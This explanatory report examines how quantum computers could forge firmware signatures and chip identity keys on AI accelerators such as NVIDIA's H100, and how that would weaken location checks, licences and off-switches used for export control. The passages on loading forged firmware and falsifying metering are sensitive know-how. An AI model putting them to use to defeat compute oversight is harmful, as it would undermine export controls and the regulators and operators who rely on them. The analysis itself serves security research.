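# Forged firmware signatures and forged chip identities: two quantum threats to deployed AI chips

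## Signing keys, secure boot and attestation on AI chips

AI accelerators are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Anyone who trusts such a chip relies on two sets of cryptographic keys. The manufacturer uses one set to control which firmware the chip will run. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. The chip can use the other set to prove to a remote party which chip it is and what firmware it has loaded. On chips now in service, both sets consist largely of RSA or elliptic-curve keys, the two most widely used kinds of public-key cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key of either kind from the public key.

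The keys also have a political role. The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved chips there. Several schemes to enforce the controls, or to verify future agreements on AI, would have chips report their location or stop working without a current licence. Forged firmware signatures and forged chip identities would undermine those schemes in different ways.

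### Signatures, hashes and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In RSA the pair comes from two large primes $p$ and $q$. The public key is the product $n = pq$ together with an exponent $e$, and the private key is an exponent $d$ such that $ed$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. To sign a number $h$, the owner computes $s = h^d \bmod n$, and anyone can confirm that $s^e \bmod n$ equals $h$. With the toy primes 3 and 11, $n$ is 33, and $e = 3$ goes with $d = 7$. The signature on the number 4 is $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$, and $16^3 \bmod 33$ is 4. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover $d$ from the public key on an ordinary computer, because that would mean factoring $n$.

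Elliptic-curve signatures are about as strong as RSA signatures but use shorter keys. The private key is a whole number $d$, and the public key is the point $Q = dG$, the sum of $d$ copies of a fixed point $G$ on the curve. Computing $Q$ from $d$ is quick, but recovering $d$ from $Q$ is infeasible for ordinary computers.

Firmware is too long to sign directly, so the manufacturer signs a hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated string. Since nobody can find a second file with the same hash, a signature on the hash authenticates the whole file.

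A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular thing, in this case a chip. Manufacturers usually arrange certificates in a chain where a root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificates of individual chips. Someone who already has the root's public key can verify the certificate of a chip they have never seen by checking each signature in the chain. A manufacturer certificate key is any private key, root or intermediate, that the manufacturer uses to sign these certificates.

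### From power-on to a checked report

At the factory, the manufacturer of a hypothetical accelerator writes two values into each chip's silicon. The first is the public half of the firmware-signing key, or a hash of it, and is the same for every chip in the product family. The second is a secret unique to that chip, which is either its device identity key or a value used to derive that key. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the public half of the device identity key.

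Secure boot begins when the accelerator powers on and runs boot code from read-only memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. This code loads a firmware image, hashes it and checks the attached signature against the built-in public key. If the check fails, the chip does not run the image. The process usually has several stages. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes how this works on servers, where a hardware root of trust checks the first firmware component and the system then validates each later one in order, up to the operating system's kernel.

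At start-up, the chip also records hashes of its firmware or configuration, called measurements, and the order in which it records them matters. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device with read-only code, a bootloader and a kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to change its own measurement, so the read-only code either signs that measurement or puts it in protected storage. A common form of such storage is a register that software can only extend, by replacing the old value with a hash of that value joined to the latest measurement. Code that loads later can therefore add to the history but not erase it. Nothing runs before the read-only code to measure it,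 so someone outside the device, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

Later, a verifier, the party or service that checks attestation reports, sends the accelerator a fresh random number and asks for a report. The chip signs that number and its measurements with the device identity key, then returns the result with its certificate chain. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The verifier follows the chain up to the manufacturer's root key and checks the report's signature with the chip's public key. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the published measurements of approved firmware. If every check succeeds, the attestation passes.

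NVIDIA runs a procedure much like this in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. A software agent on the host machine collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. That service compares them with manifests that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations; owners of the older Hopper chips get the monitoring without it. NVIDIA certifies the chip, publishes the reference values and does the checking. Even a separate verifier may rely on NVIDIA to check the GPU. Intel says its Trust Authority service verifies the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

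The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier needs privileges to grant or withhold based on attestation results, because results that go into an unread log protect nothing. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, the privilege is a decryption key that the owner of a machine-learning model releases only to a device that has passed attestation.

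### Two questions with the roles reversed

Secure boot determines whether code may run on a chip. The chip performs this check itself, without a network connection, and nobody outside learns the result. Attestation lets an outsider verify which chip it is dealing with and what that chip is running. The chip signs this information and the outsider checks the signature, but the chip keeps computing whatever the outsider concludes.

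Secure boot and attestation can treat an old firmware version differently. Suppose the manufacturer signs version 1, discovers a flaw in it and issues version 2. The signature on version 1 is still valid, so secure boot accepts it unless the chip has separate rollback protection. An attestation report would contain version 1's hash, and a verifier with up-to-date reference values would reject it. The Trusted Computing Group counts checking that a fix has reached the machines among attestation's main uses.

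The reversal also determines where each private key is kept. The firmware-signing key never leaves the manufacturer, so nobody can extract it by cutting open a chip. A device identity key has to be inside the chip, or derivable there, so a physical attack on one chip might yield that chip's key. Physical attacks are a current concern. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges that the firmware checks on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs would probably not withstand an adversary with physical access to the hardware. A quantum attack would need only the public key, so it would not matter where the private key is kept.

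### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Peter Shor published the relevant algorithm in 1994. For RSA, it starts with a number $a$ and the remainders left when successive powers of $a$ are divided by $n$. These remainders eventually repeat, and the length $r$ of the cycle can be used to find the factors of $n$. An ordinary computer has no fast way to find $r$ when $n$ is large. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers for a huge range of exponents in superposition, then apply the quantum Fourier transform, which makes a measurement likely to reveal $r$.

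The remaining steps are simple arithmetic. In the toy example with $n = 33$, the powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1 before they repeat, so $r = 10$. Half of $r$ is 5, and $5^5$ leaves 23. Subtracting and adding 1 gives 22 and 24, whose greatest common divisors with 33 are the primes 11 and 3. Anyone who knows both primes can compute $d = 7$ and start signing. If a choice of $a$ fails, one tries another. The elliptic-curve version looks for a period in two variables. The expression $xG + yQ$ keeps its value when $x$ rises by $d$ and $y$ falls by 1, so the period reveals $d$.

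The quantum algorithm recovers the owner's actual private key. A signature made with that key is mathematically as valid as the manufacturer's own, so checking the signature cannot expose the forgery. No publicly known quantum computer can yet run the algorithm on keys of the size in use.

Hashes and symmetric secrets, where both parties hold the same key, lack the repeating structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. A 256-bit secret would still take around $2^{128}$ steps, far beyond any plausible machine. An attacker therefore could not craft malicious firmware whose hash matches an approved version, so measurements remain reliable, but the signature that accompanies the hash is vulnerable.

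*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a licensing circuit for AI chips. Because quantum computers might forge licences that depend on common public-key algorithms, Petrie suggests that some of the circuits use 256-bit symmetric keys and the AES-256 cipher instead. Chips with these circuits would hold a secret worth stealing, unlike chips with the public-key version, and the licence issuer would have to keep a copy of every such secret.

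### The policies that rely on these keys

Location checking has advanced the furthest. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before a chip answers a server limits how far the chip can be from that server. In December 2024, CNAS proposed placing servers around the world for this purpose, and thought that NVIDIA's existing attestation interface might already provide the core function needed on the chip. The delay shows only that something nearby replied, so the reply must also be signed with the device identity key to show that it came from the chip in question.

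NVIDIA has since built a tool of this type, which estimates a chip's country from GPU telemetry and the time it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed. NVIDIA first presented its fleet software as opt-in. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips in export-control audits. The company put coverage at over 100,000 GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly that number as an example of what one leading developer uses to train its models, so the deployment is still small.

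A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would legally require chip tracking. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government of suspected diversion. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence package. How much the bill would rely on cryptographic keys is unsettled. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes March 2026 committee text that accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, location pings and "company attestations",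 which appears to mean declarations by firms, not signed reports from chips. Shor's algorithm poses a considerable threat to a ping-based system but little threat to physical inspections.

Usage licences for whole chips are still a proposal. In Petrie's design, each accelerator contains thousands of small circuits. Each circuit generates a random number, waits for an authorising body to sign it, and, as in secure boot, checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the chip. A valid licence adds to an allowance that computation uses up, and when the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the function it controls. O'Gara and colleagues note that some hardware-enabled mechanisms might need only new firmware or drivers on top of existing secure boot. A licence check of that kind would be only as secure as the firmware-signing key. The closest commercial equivalents are operating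 licences, mentioned by CNAS, that let some firms remotely deactivate particular chip features.

NVIDIA does not acknowledge any feature for remotely disabling an entire accelerator. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. Petrie doubts that a remote shutdown command would work, since a smuggler can keep a chip shielded and offline, so his design shuts the chip down when its licence expires.

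Another proposal is to use attestation to count declared chips. Under an agreement to limit AI computing, a state or company might declare how many accelerators it has, and a verifier would want to confirm the figure without visiting every rack. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which hardware would report how many accelerators a training cluster connects, so that outsiders could test claims about the size of a training run. Fleet Intelligence already gives owners an inventory of their own GPUs. An outside verifier who relied on attestation would in effect be counting device identity keys, and the total would be right only if each certified key belonged to one real chip and only that chip could sign with it.

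## Which keys deployed AI chips carry

NVIDIA gives only an outline of the keys in its accelerators. Its white papers omit many technical details, its patents are worded broadly enough to fit several designs, and most of the security firmware is closed-source. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University met all these obstacles when they examined the H100, the main data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026). Their study, open-source driver code and NVIDIA's documents together establish several of the algorithms in use but leave important gaps.

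### The firmware key on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Hopper GPUs and their Blackwell successors contain a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). It starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, and it runs independently of the server's main processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP finishes its own secure boot before the operating system loads the GPU driver. The driver then sends the FSP one message to start the rest of the firmware.

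The message contains a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key of about 3,000 bits, an RSA signature and the memory address of a firmware image. The image contains the "first mutable code", a program for another processor on the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP). The FSP checks the signature against the supplied key and hash and starts the program if the check succeeds. The first mutable code then authenticates and launches the much larger firmware that manages the GPU.

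In *gpu* (Hubbard, 2026), a June patch to the open-source nova-core driver, the hash takes 48 bytes, and the public key and signature take up to 384 bytes each. The key field therefore holds at most 3,072 bits, just enough for the modulus $n$ of an RSA-3072 key. It has no room for a separate exponent $e$, which is presumably fixed.

The driver copies the hash, key and signature out of the firmware file on the server's disk. NVIDIA typically bundles these files with its driver releases, as Gu and colleagues note, so anyone who downloads the driver also has the public key. The file holds one public key and one signature, so every GPU that loads it must accept the same key. Neither the driver code nor its documentation shows whether NVIDIA uses one key for all Hopper and Blackwell products or several.

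The driver evidence establishes the algorithm for only one signature in this boot sequence, RSA-3072. Other components check the FSP's own firmware before it runs, and the first mutable code checks the management firmware. The algorithms for those checks are undocumented.

On older Ampere GPUs such as the A100, a processor called SEC2 starts from read-only memory and runs a loader, which then starts the GSP firmware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), describes firmware authentication with AES on the still older V100. AES is a symmetric cipher, so Shor's algorithm would not break that check. Nertney adds that Ampere introduced an external microcontroller that can detect firmware NVIDIA has revoked.

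### How the chip recognises NVIDIA's key

If the FSP checked the signature only against a key that arrives with the firmware, an attacker could pass the check by generating a new RSA key pair, signing a malicious image with the private key and putting the matching public key in the message. The FSP must therefore also compare the supplied key with something already inside the chip. The Linux kernel documentation does not explain how it does this, and Hubbard's code just passes the key along.

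Chips usually store a hash of the genuine public key in read-only memory or in fuses, which are switches that the manufacturer sets permanently. The chip hashes the key it receives and rejects the key if the result differs from the stored hash. Storing the hash saves space, because a 48-byte hash is an eighth the size of a 384-byte key. NVIDIA may well use this method, but that is an inference from common practice.

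Whether NVIDIA could replace the key on GPUs it has already sold depends on where the key's hash is stored. A hash in read-only memory is permanent, while a bank of fuses might include hashes of spare keys or allow NVIDIA to revoke one key and switch to another. But a spare RSA key would not help much against a quantum computer, which could break it the same way it broke the first. The GPU would need to check a different kind of signature.

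An update might provide this for part of the sequence. If the code that checks the first mutable code is in the FSP's updatable firmware, NVIDIA could in principle replace the RSA check with a post-quantum one. But the FSP's read-only code would still check that firmware's signature with whatever algorithm NVIDIA built into it at the factory. An attacker who could forge that signature could install firmware that skips the new check.

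### How the H100 study was done

The researchers used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. They assigned one GPU to a virtual machine and enabled confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware hides data from the server's operator. Since they could not watch the GPU's internal processors directly, they recorded what went in and out. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They also intercepted the functions that fetch attestation reports and certificates.

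The team extracted the certificates and reports from a working system and watched the driver start the GSP. Their account of what each processor does inside the GPU rests on weaker evidence, because they partly reconstructed it from patents, a conference talk and a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum.

The forum post gives the overall boot order. An external security controller, Microchip's CEC1736, comes first on boards that have one. The FSP follows, then the GSP, and finally SEC2, which handles confidential-computing tasks on the H100. The external controller and the FSP's read-only code both authenticate the FSP's firmware. Altered firmware would have to pass both checks, but Gu and colleagues do not report whether the checks depend on the same key.

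The team could not determine how the GSP hands over to SEC2, because the transfer happens inside the chip. The order is even less clear on Blackwell, where NVIDIA's driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP, but the Linux kernel documentation describes a boot sequence that does not involve SEC2. Both may be correct if the hardware supports two routes.

It is also unclear which processor produces attestation reports. Speakers in a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference said the FSP does, but according to NVIDIA's patents, it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA has been moving functions between the two. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It also doesn't matter for a quantum attack on the identity key, which needs only the public half of the key pair. But it could matter if an attacker forges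 firmware, because code running on one processor might be unable to reach a key reserved for another.

### The H100's identity key and certificates

Each H100 has its own 384-bit elliptic-curve identity key. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns the private half into the chip's fuses, keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half during manufacturing. If there are copies to destroy, some equipment presumably handles the private half before the chip leaves the factory. Afterwards, if the procedure works as described, NVIDIA has no copy that someone could steal.

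Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2 can reach this key. But they also link the chip's identity certificate to the GSP's read-only code, and say that the GPU derives its reporting key as the GSP's first mutable code loads. They do not explain how the GSP and SEC2 work together, so SEC2's exclusive access is less certain than the existence of the fused key.

The GPU signs attestation reports with a second private key, the attestation key, rather than with its identity key. It derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It repeats this at every full reset and gets the same key unless the measurements have changed, as they can after a firmware update. The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, so anyone who recovers the identity key can certify an attestation key of their own.

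Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain on the H100:

1. The root certificate, which NVIDIA signs with the root key itself.
2. The model certificate.
3. The provisioner certificate, whose key signs the certificates of individual GPUs.
4. The device identity certificate, for the key in the chip's fuses.
5. The attestation certificate, for the key that signs reports.

The verifier gets the first three certificates from the driver and the last two from the GPU. It then replaces the driver's root certificate with a trusted local copy, because an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false root. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Nertney gives the signature algorithm of the root, model, provisioner or attestation keys.

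This arrangement makes some keys much easier to replace than others. The upper three certificates are stored outside the GPU, so NVIDIA could in principle create a new root with a post-quantum algorithm, sign new certificates for existing chips and distribute them in a driver update. Verifiers would also need the new root. But the elliptic-curve key in the fuses, which Gu and colleagues describe as immutable, would stay the same, so the new chain would certify a device key that a quantum computer could still recover.

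A verifier can also check whether a device identity certificate is still valid through an online NVIDIA service described in the company's *API Documentation*. Gu and colleagues saw the verifier query NVIDIA's service several times while checking the certificate chain. Revoking a certificate could stop a verifier from trusting a compromised key, but it would not give the genuine chip a new key.

People other than a chip's owner can obtain the public half of its identity key, because the chip's device identity certificate contains it. Nertney writes that a user can get the certificate from the chip or from NVIDIA's Device Identity Service, using an identifier embedded in every GPU. During remote attestation, the certificate also goes to NVIDIA's attestation service along with the report.

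NVIDIA uses a separate certificate chain to sign reference values, the approved measurements for each driver and firmware version. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, which has room for 64 measurements. It then downloads the matching reference files from NVIDIA and checks their signatures against a different root. An attacker who forged one of these signatures could add altered firmware to the approved list, so the signing key also needs protection. The study does not document which algorithm that key uses.

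The H100 also creates temporary keys to protect data travelling between it and the server's processor. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them, all derived from one secret that the driver and GPU negotiate at the start of a session. Recovering these keys would expose or endanger the data in that session, but the keys do not authorise firmware or identify the chip to an outside verifier.

### Certificates on NVIDIA's switches and network cards

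NVIDIA documents its networking hardware more fully. Its *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch tray of the GB200 NVL, a Blackwell system in which switch chips connect many GPUs. Small external security chips report on the firmware of the management controller, the main processor, the switch chips and a programmable chip. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip, reports on the operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings. The external security chips and the TPM all record SHA-384 hashes and sign with ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that uses a standard 384-bit curve.

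NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes four levels of key for the TPM in a switch tray:

- Level 1 is NVIDIA's identity root, which certifies level 2.
- Level 2 is an intermediate key that NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters.
- Level 3 consists of keys for the factories, with several at each one, and these certify individual devices.
- Level 4 is the device's own attestation key, whose private half is in the TPM.

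Anyone can look up some of the manufacturer's public keys. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* provides the root certificate for the newer VR NVL switch tray, along with one level 2 certificate and four level 3 certificates. The level 3 certificates are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, so there may be others. NVIDIA also publishes root, level 2 and level 3 certificates for its devices.

Network cards have a longer certificate chain. On the ConnectX-8, a high-speed network adapter, the first three certificates come with the device's firmware image. The factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory, and the card generates the fifth and sixth when it boots. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* explains that the fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable code, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The sixth certificate's key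 signs the reports. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same structure for a network card with its own processors, and its *ConnectX-9 Certificates* does so for the ConnectX-8's successor. None of the three documents names a signature algorithm.

Customers can add their own certificate chains to these cards, which would let a data-centre operator vouch for its hardware without relying on NVIDIA's root. But the external security chips in the switch tray support only attestation certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*.

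These details may not apply to GPUs. NVIDIA's networking attestation guide lists the ConnectX-7, 8 and 9, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip as the devices it covers. The H100's chain has five certificates, including a model certificate, and matches neither of the networking chains. The H100's identity key is the same length as the switch tray's keys and may use the same curve, but Nertney does not name the curve.

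### Caliptra and post-quantum keys

Caliptra is an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks firmware and holds the chip's identity. Chip makers can build it into processors, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the Linux Foundation project that maintains the design, names AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors to version 2.0 of the specification. It also lists Google and Microsoft as committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The commitments don't specify particular products, so they don't show which keys an AMD accelerator or a Google Tensor Processing Unit carries. Amazon Web Services is not listed as a contributor or a committed user, but its Trainium chips could have their own comparable protections.

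In this design, the manufacturer fuses a 384-bit hash of descriptors of its public keys into the chip, so that the chip can recognise a genuine firmware key. In the fuse table for version 2.0, CHIPS Alliance specifies an elliptic-curve key together with either an LMS or an ML-DSA key. Shor's algorithm does not break LMS, which builds signatures from hash functions, or ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical problems about lattices.

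Earlier chips with Caliptra may have less protection. The first version of Caliptra used a fused hash of four elliptic-curve keys and 32 LMS keys. According to CHIPS Alliance, it also had a fuse setting that made the chip check only the elliptic-curve signature on firmware. A chip could therefore include the LMS keys without requiring an LMS signature. A CHIPS Alliance conference presentation (2025) lists ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, among the later features on its roadmap.

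CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends one way for a manufacturer to load these keys, though chip makers can choose another. In its reference layout, the factory fills 16 slots with hashes of manufacturer keys before the chip enters service. Once the chip is in use, the manufacturer can still set fuses to revoke individual elliptic-curve, LMS or ML-DSA keys in any slot, but it cannot write a new hash into a section that the factory has locked. A manufacturer that wants to abandon elliptic-curve signatures later would therefore need to have the post-quantum keys ready before selling the chip.

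Unlike the H100, a Caliptra chip derives its identity keys from a secret seed loaded at the factory. It then asks an external certificate authority to certify them. The chip has two identity certificates, one for an elliptic-curve key on the 384-bit curve, with a 96-byte signature, and one for an ML-DSA-87 key, with a 4,627-byte signature. The ML-DSA certificate helps against quantum attacks only if the verifier requires it, because an attacker can ignore the stronger key if the verifier also accepts the elliptic-curve certificate alone.

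The owner can also add random values to the fuses after purchase. The original seed stays fixed, but the chip uses the added values when it derives further keys. According to CHIPS Alliance, renewable identities help when equipment changes hands, because the new owner does not have to rely on the previous owner's identity.

The Caliptra 2.0 specification shows that a data-centre chip can have post-quantum keys for both firmware and identity, but it is not evidence that any accelerator on sale has them. NVIDIA contributed to Caliptra, but CHIPS Alliance does not list it among the committed users.

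### The keys compared

The table shows what the NVIDIA documents, driver code and study described above establish about each key. "Undocumented" means that these sources do not settle the point.

| Key | Algorithm | Chips covered | Who sees the public half | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key for the first mutable code, Hopper and Blackwell | RSA-3072 with SHA-384 | Every GPU that loads the same firmware file; full extent undocumented | Anyone with the driver's firmware files | Undocumented, as is the way the chip recognises the genuine key |
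| Firmware-signing keys for the FSP's own firmware and the GPU management firmware | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| H100 device identity key | 384-bit elliptic curve; curve not named | One | NVIDIA, the server that hosts the chip, and anyone who obtains the certificate | No; the private half is in fuses |
| H100 attestation key | Undocumented | One | Verifiers that receive its certificate | Yes; it changes with the measured firmware |
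| Manufacturer certificate keys for the H100 (root, model, provisioner) | Undocumented | Many; the number under each key is undocumented | Anyone with the certificates supplied by the driver | In principle, through new certificates and a new root at each verifier |
| Signing key for H100 reference values | Undocumented | All GPUs running the firmware that the file describes | Anyone who downloads the file with its certificates | In principle, through new files and an update to verifiers |
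| GB200 switch-tray attestation keys | ECDSA P-384 | One component each | Verifiers that retrieve the certificates | Undocumented |
| Manufacturer certificate keys for switch trays | Undocumented | The root covers many devices; each factory has several level 3 keys | Anyone, for the published certificates | Undocumented |
| Caliptra 2.0 firmware-signing keys | Elliptic curve, with LMS or ML-DSA | The manufacturer decides | Anyone with a firmware image that includes the keys | The manufacturer can revoke keys; in the reference layout, the factory sets all the hashes |
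| Caliptra 2.0 device identity keys | 384-bit elliptic curve and ML-DSA-87 | One | Verifiers that receive the certificates | No, but the owner can add values for deriving further keys |

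## What an attacker can do with a forged firmware signature

Suppose an attacker has used a quantum computer to recover the key a manufacturer uses to sign firmware for a family of AI chips, but has no other keys, so the chips' identity keys and the manufacturer's certificate keys remain secret. The attacker can sign any program they write for those chips, and secure boot will accept it. What the attacker gains depends mainly on who controls the servers and how the chips protect the secrets behind their attestation reports.

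### One key for every chip in the family

The signature covers only the firmware image, which contains nothing specific to one chip, so a forged image that one chip accepts will start on every other chip that trusts the same key. The attacker needs the quantum computer only once, to recover the private key. An ordinary computer can then sign each new version in a fraction of a second, and anyone can copy the signed file. A government that owned the quantum computer could give companies signed files without giving them the private key.

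In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a way to license AI chips through a firmware update. He gives the highest priority to stopping attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Physical tampering may need expensive equipment and may not work reliably on chip after chip, but forged firmware can be installed on more chips at almost no cost. Petrie's later paper on off-switches aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Breaking one firmware-signing key would let an attacker forge firmware for 10,000 chips of the same family, whereas obtaining those chips' device identity keys would require breaking 10,000 public keys.

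An attacker could also steal the manufacturer's signing key or get an employee to approve altered firmware, two possibilities considered in the 2024 design. Either would have the same effect as a quantum attack. A manufacturer can guard against both with secure storage and strict access rules, but these don't protect against Shor's algorithm. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage, as Petrie suggests for the keys that authorise usage licences. With 20 batches, the attacker would need up to 20 quantum calculations instead of one.

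### Getting the firmware onto the chip

Even with a valid forged signature, someone still has to replace the genuine firmware image on each server or circuit board.

A GPU's owner can easily load a forged firmware image. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs load their first mutable code from a file on the server's disk, which the owner controls. Gu and colleagues assume in their threat model for confidential computing that whoever controls the server can also update the GPU's firmware or rewrite the firmware stored on the board. NVIDIA's signature is meant to stop that person from loading unapproved code. An owner with thousands of GPUs could probably distribute a forged image with the tools used for ordinary driver updates.

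An outsider would first have to break into the data centre's systems or slip the forged image into a software update, and the firmware-signing key does not help with either. An outsider who got that far could run code beneath the operating system, where it might read the AI models in the GPU's memory or sabotage the computation. The driver supplies the first mutable code at each start, so a forged copy would presumably last only until someone restored the genuine file.

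Export controls and usage licences mostly restrict the chips' owners. Delivering the code is hardly an obstacle for a smuggler, who has the chips, runs the servers and can keep them offline. It is much harder for a foreign intelligence service that wants to sabotage a data centre.

A cloud company controls its servers even when confidential computing is on, so it could install forged firmware on a GPU. The customer would then depend on attestation to detect it. Some customers could also deliver forged firmware themselves. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the NVIDIA driver ran inside the virtual machine to which they had assigned the GPU. Someone who rents a whole GPU with this setup may be able to choose the first mutable code it runs.

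### Which controls fall with the key

Petrie's 2024 design shows how completely a firmware control depends on the manufacturer's signature. A regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. His example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. After secure boot, the chip checks the regulator's signature and the identifier, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero.

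The chip checks licences against a copy of the regulator's public key stored in the firmware image, where only the manufacturer's signature protects it. Someone who can forge that signature can replace the key or remove the licence check. Signing licences with a post-quantum algorithm would not prevent this, and neither would requiring signatures from several regulators, which Petrie suggests as protection against a leaked licence key.

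Firmware controls are attractive because they can work on chips already in use. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support his licences within a year, while a hardware version would take two to four years and work only on new chips. For location checks, NVIDIA would need only a firmware update to let its existing chips communicate with the landmark servers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware updates that would make chips verify their surroundings and lock themselves after tampering. It presents these measures as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, without claiming perfect security. A forged firmware signature would let an attacker remove the controls that could reach deployed chips soonest.

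Forged firmware can leave a landmark server's request unanswered and keep the chip working when the genuine firmware would have locked it, but it cannot make a distant chip answer the server faster.

Some controls would combine circuits with firmware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms, including the use of performance counters already in H100 GPUs. These circuits count events such as arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Forged firmware might not be able to stop the counting, but it could change the figures before anyone outside saw them. Ansari rates using these counters as the weakest form of on-chip metering against a determined adversary, because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

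According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP has an interface for changing some chip features without a firmware update, including confidential computing and the configuration of NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other. If a manufacturer limited those connections through such a setting, forged FSP firmware could probably lift the limit, though the attacker might need a different signing key to forge it. The forged firmware could not restore a connection that the manufacturer had permanently cut in the hardware.

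Petrie's off-switch circuits would survive forged firmware because they treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. The chip's firmware would only carry random numbers out and licences in. Forged firmware could fail to deliver the licences, which would shut the chip down, but it could not create a valid one. However, the main version of the circuit has its own elliptic-curve public key, which an attacker with a quantum computer could break separately.

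Petrie also describes a circuit that uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in it and gives the authorising body a copy. For each licence, the circuit picks 50 positions at random, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. After 100 licences, the owner has learned at most 5,000 bits, so on average about 25 of the next 50 are still unknown. Guessing them could take $2^{25}$ attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second. A quantum computer would not speed this up, because every guess has to go through the circuit.

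Ansari's review also covers a proposal for a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. Forged accelerator firmware would not affect this processor. But the processor would presumably need its own firmware, which an attacker could also forge if its maker had used RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Regulators can't use this design or the off-switch circuits now. Ansari says on-chip metering needs more research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely.

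Forged firmware would leave controls outside the chip largely unaffected. Cloud companies could still check their customers' identities and keep billing records, and inspectors could still measure a building's electricity use. Software that identifies AI training might be less reliable. Ansari reports that classifiers have reached 95% accuracy on cooperative systems by combining power consumption, network traffic, processor utilisation and memory bandwidth. Equipment elsewhere in the data centre can measure power and network traffic, but if the other two figures come from the accelerator, forged firmware could falsify them.

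### How a DICE chip exposes forged firmware

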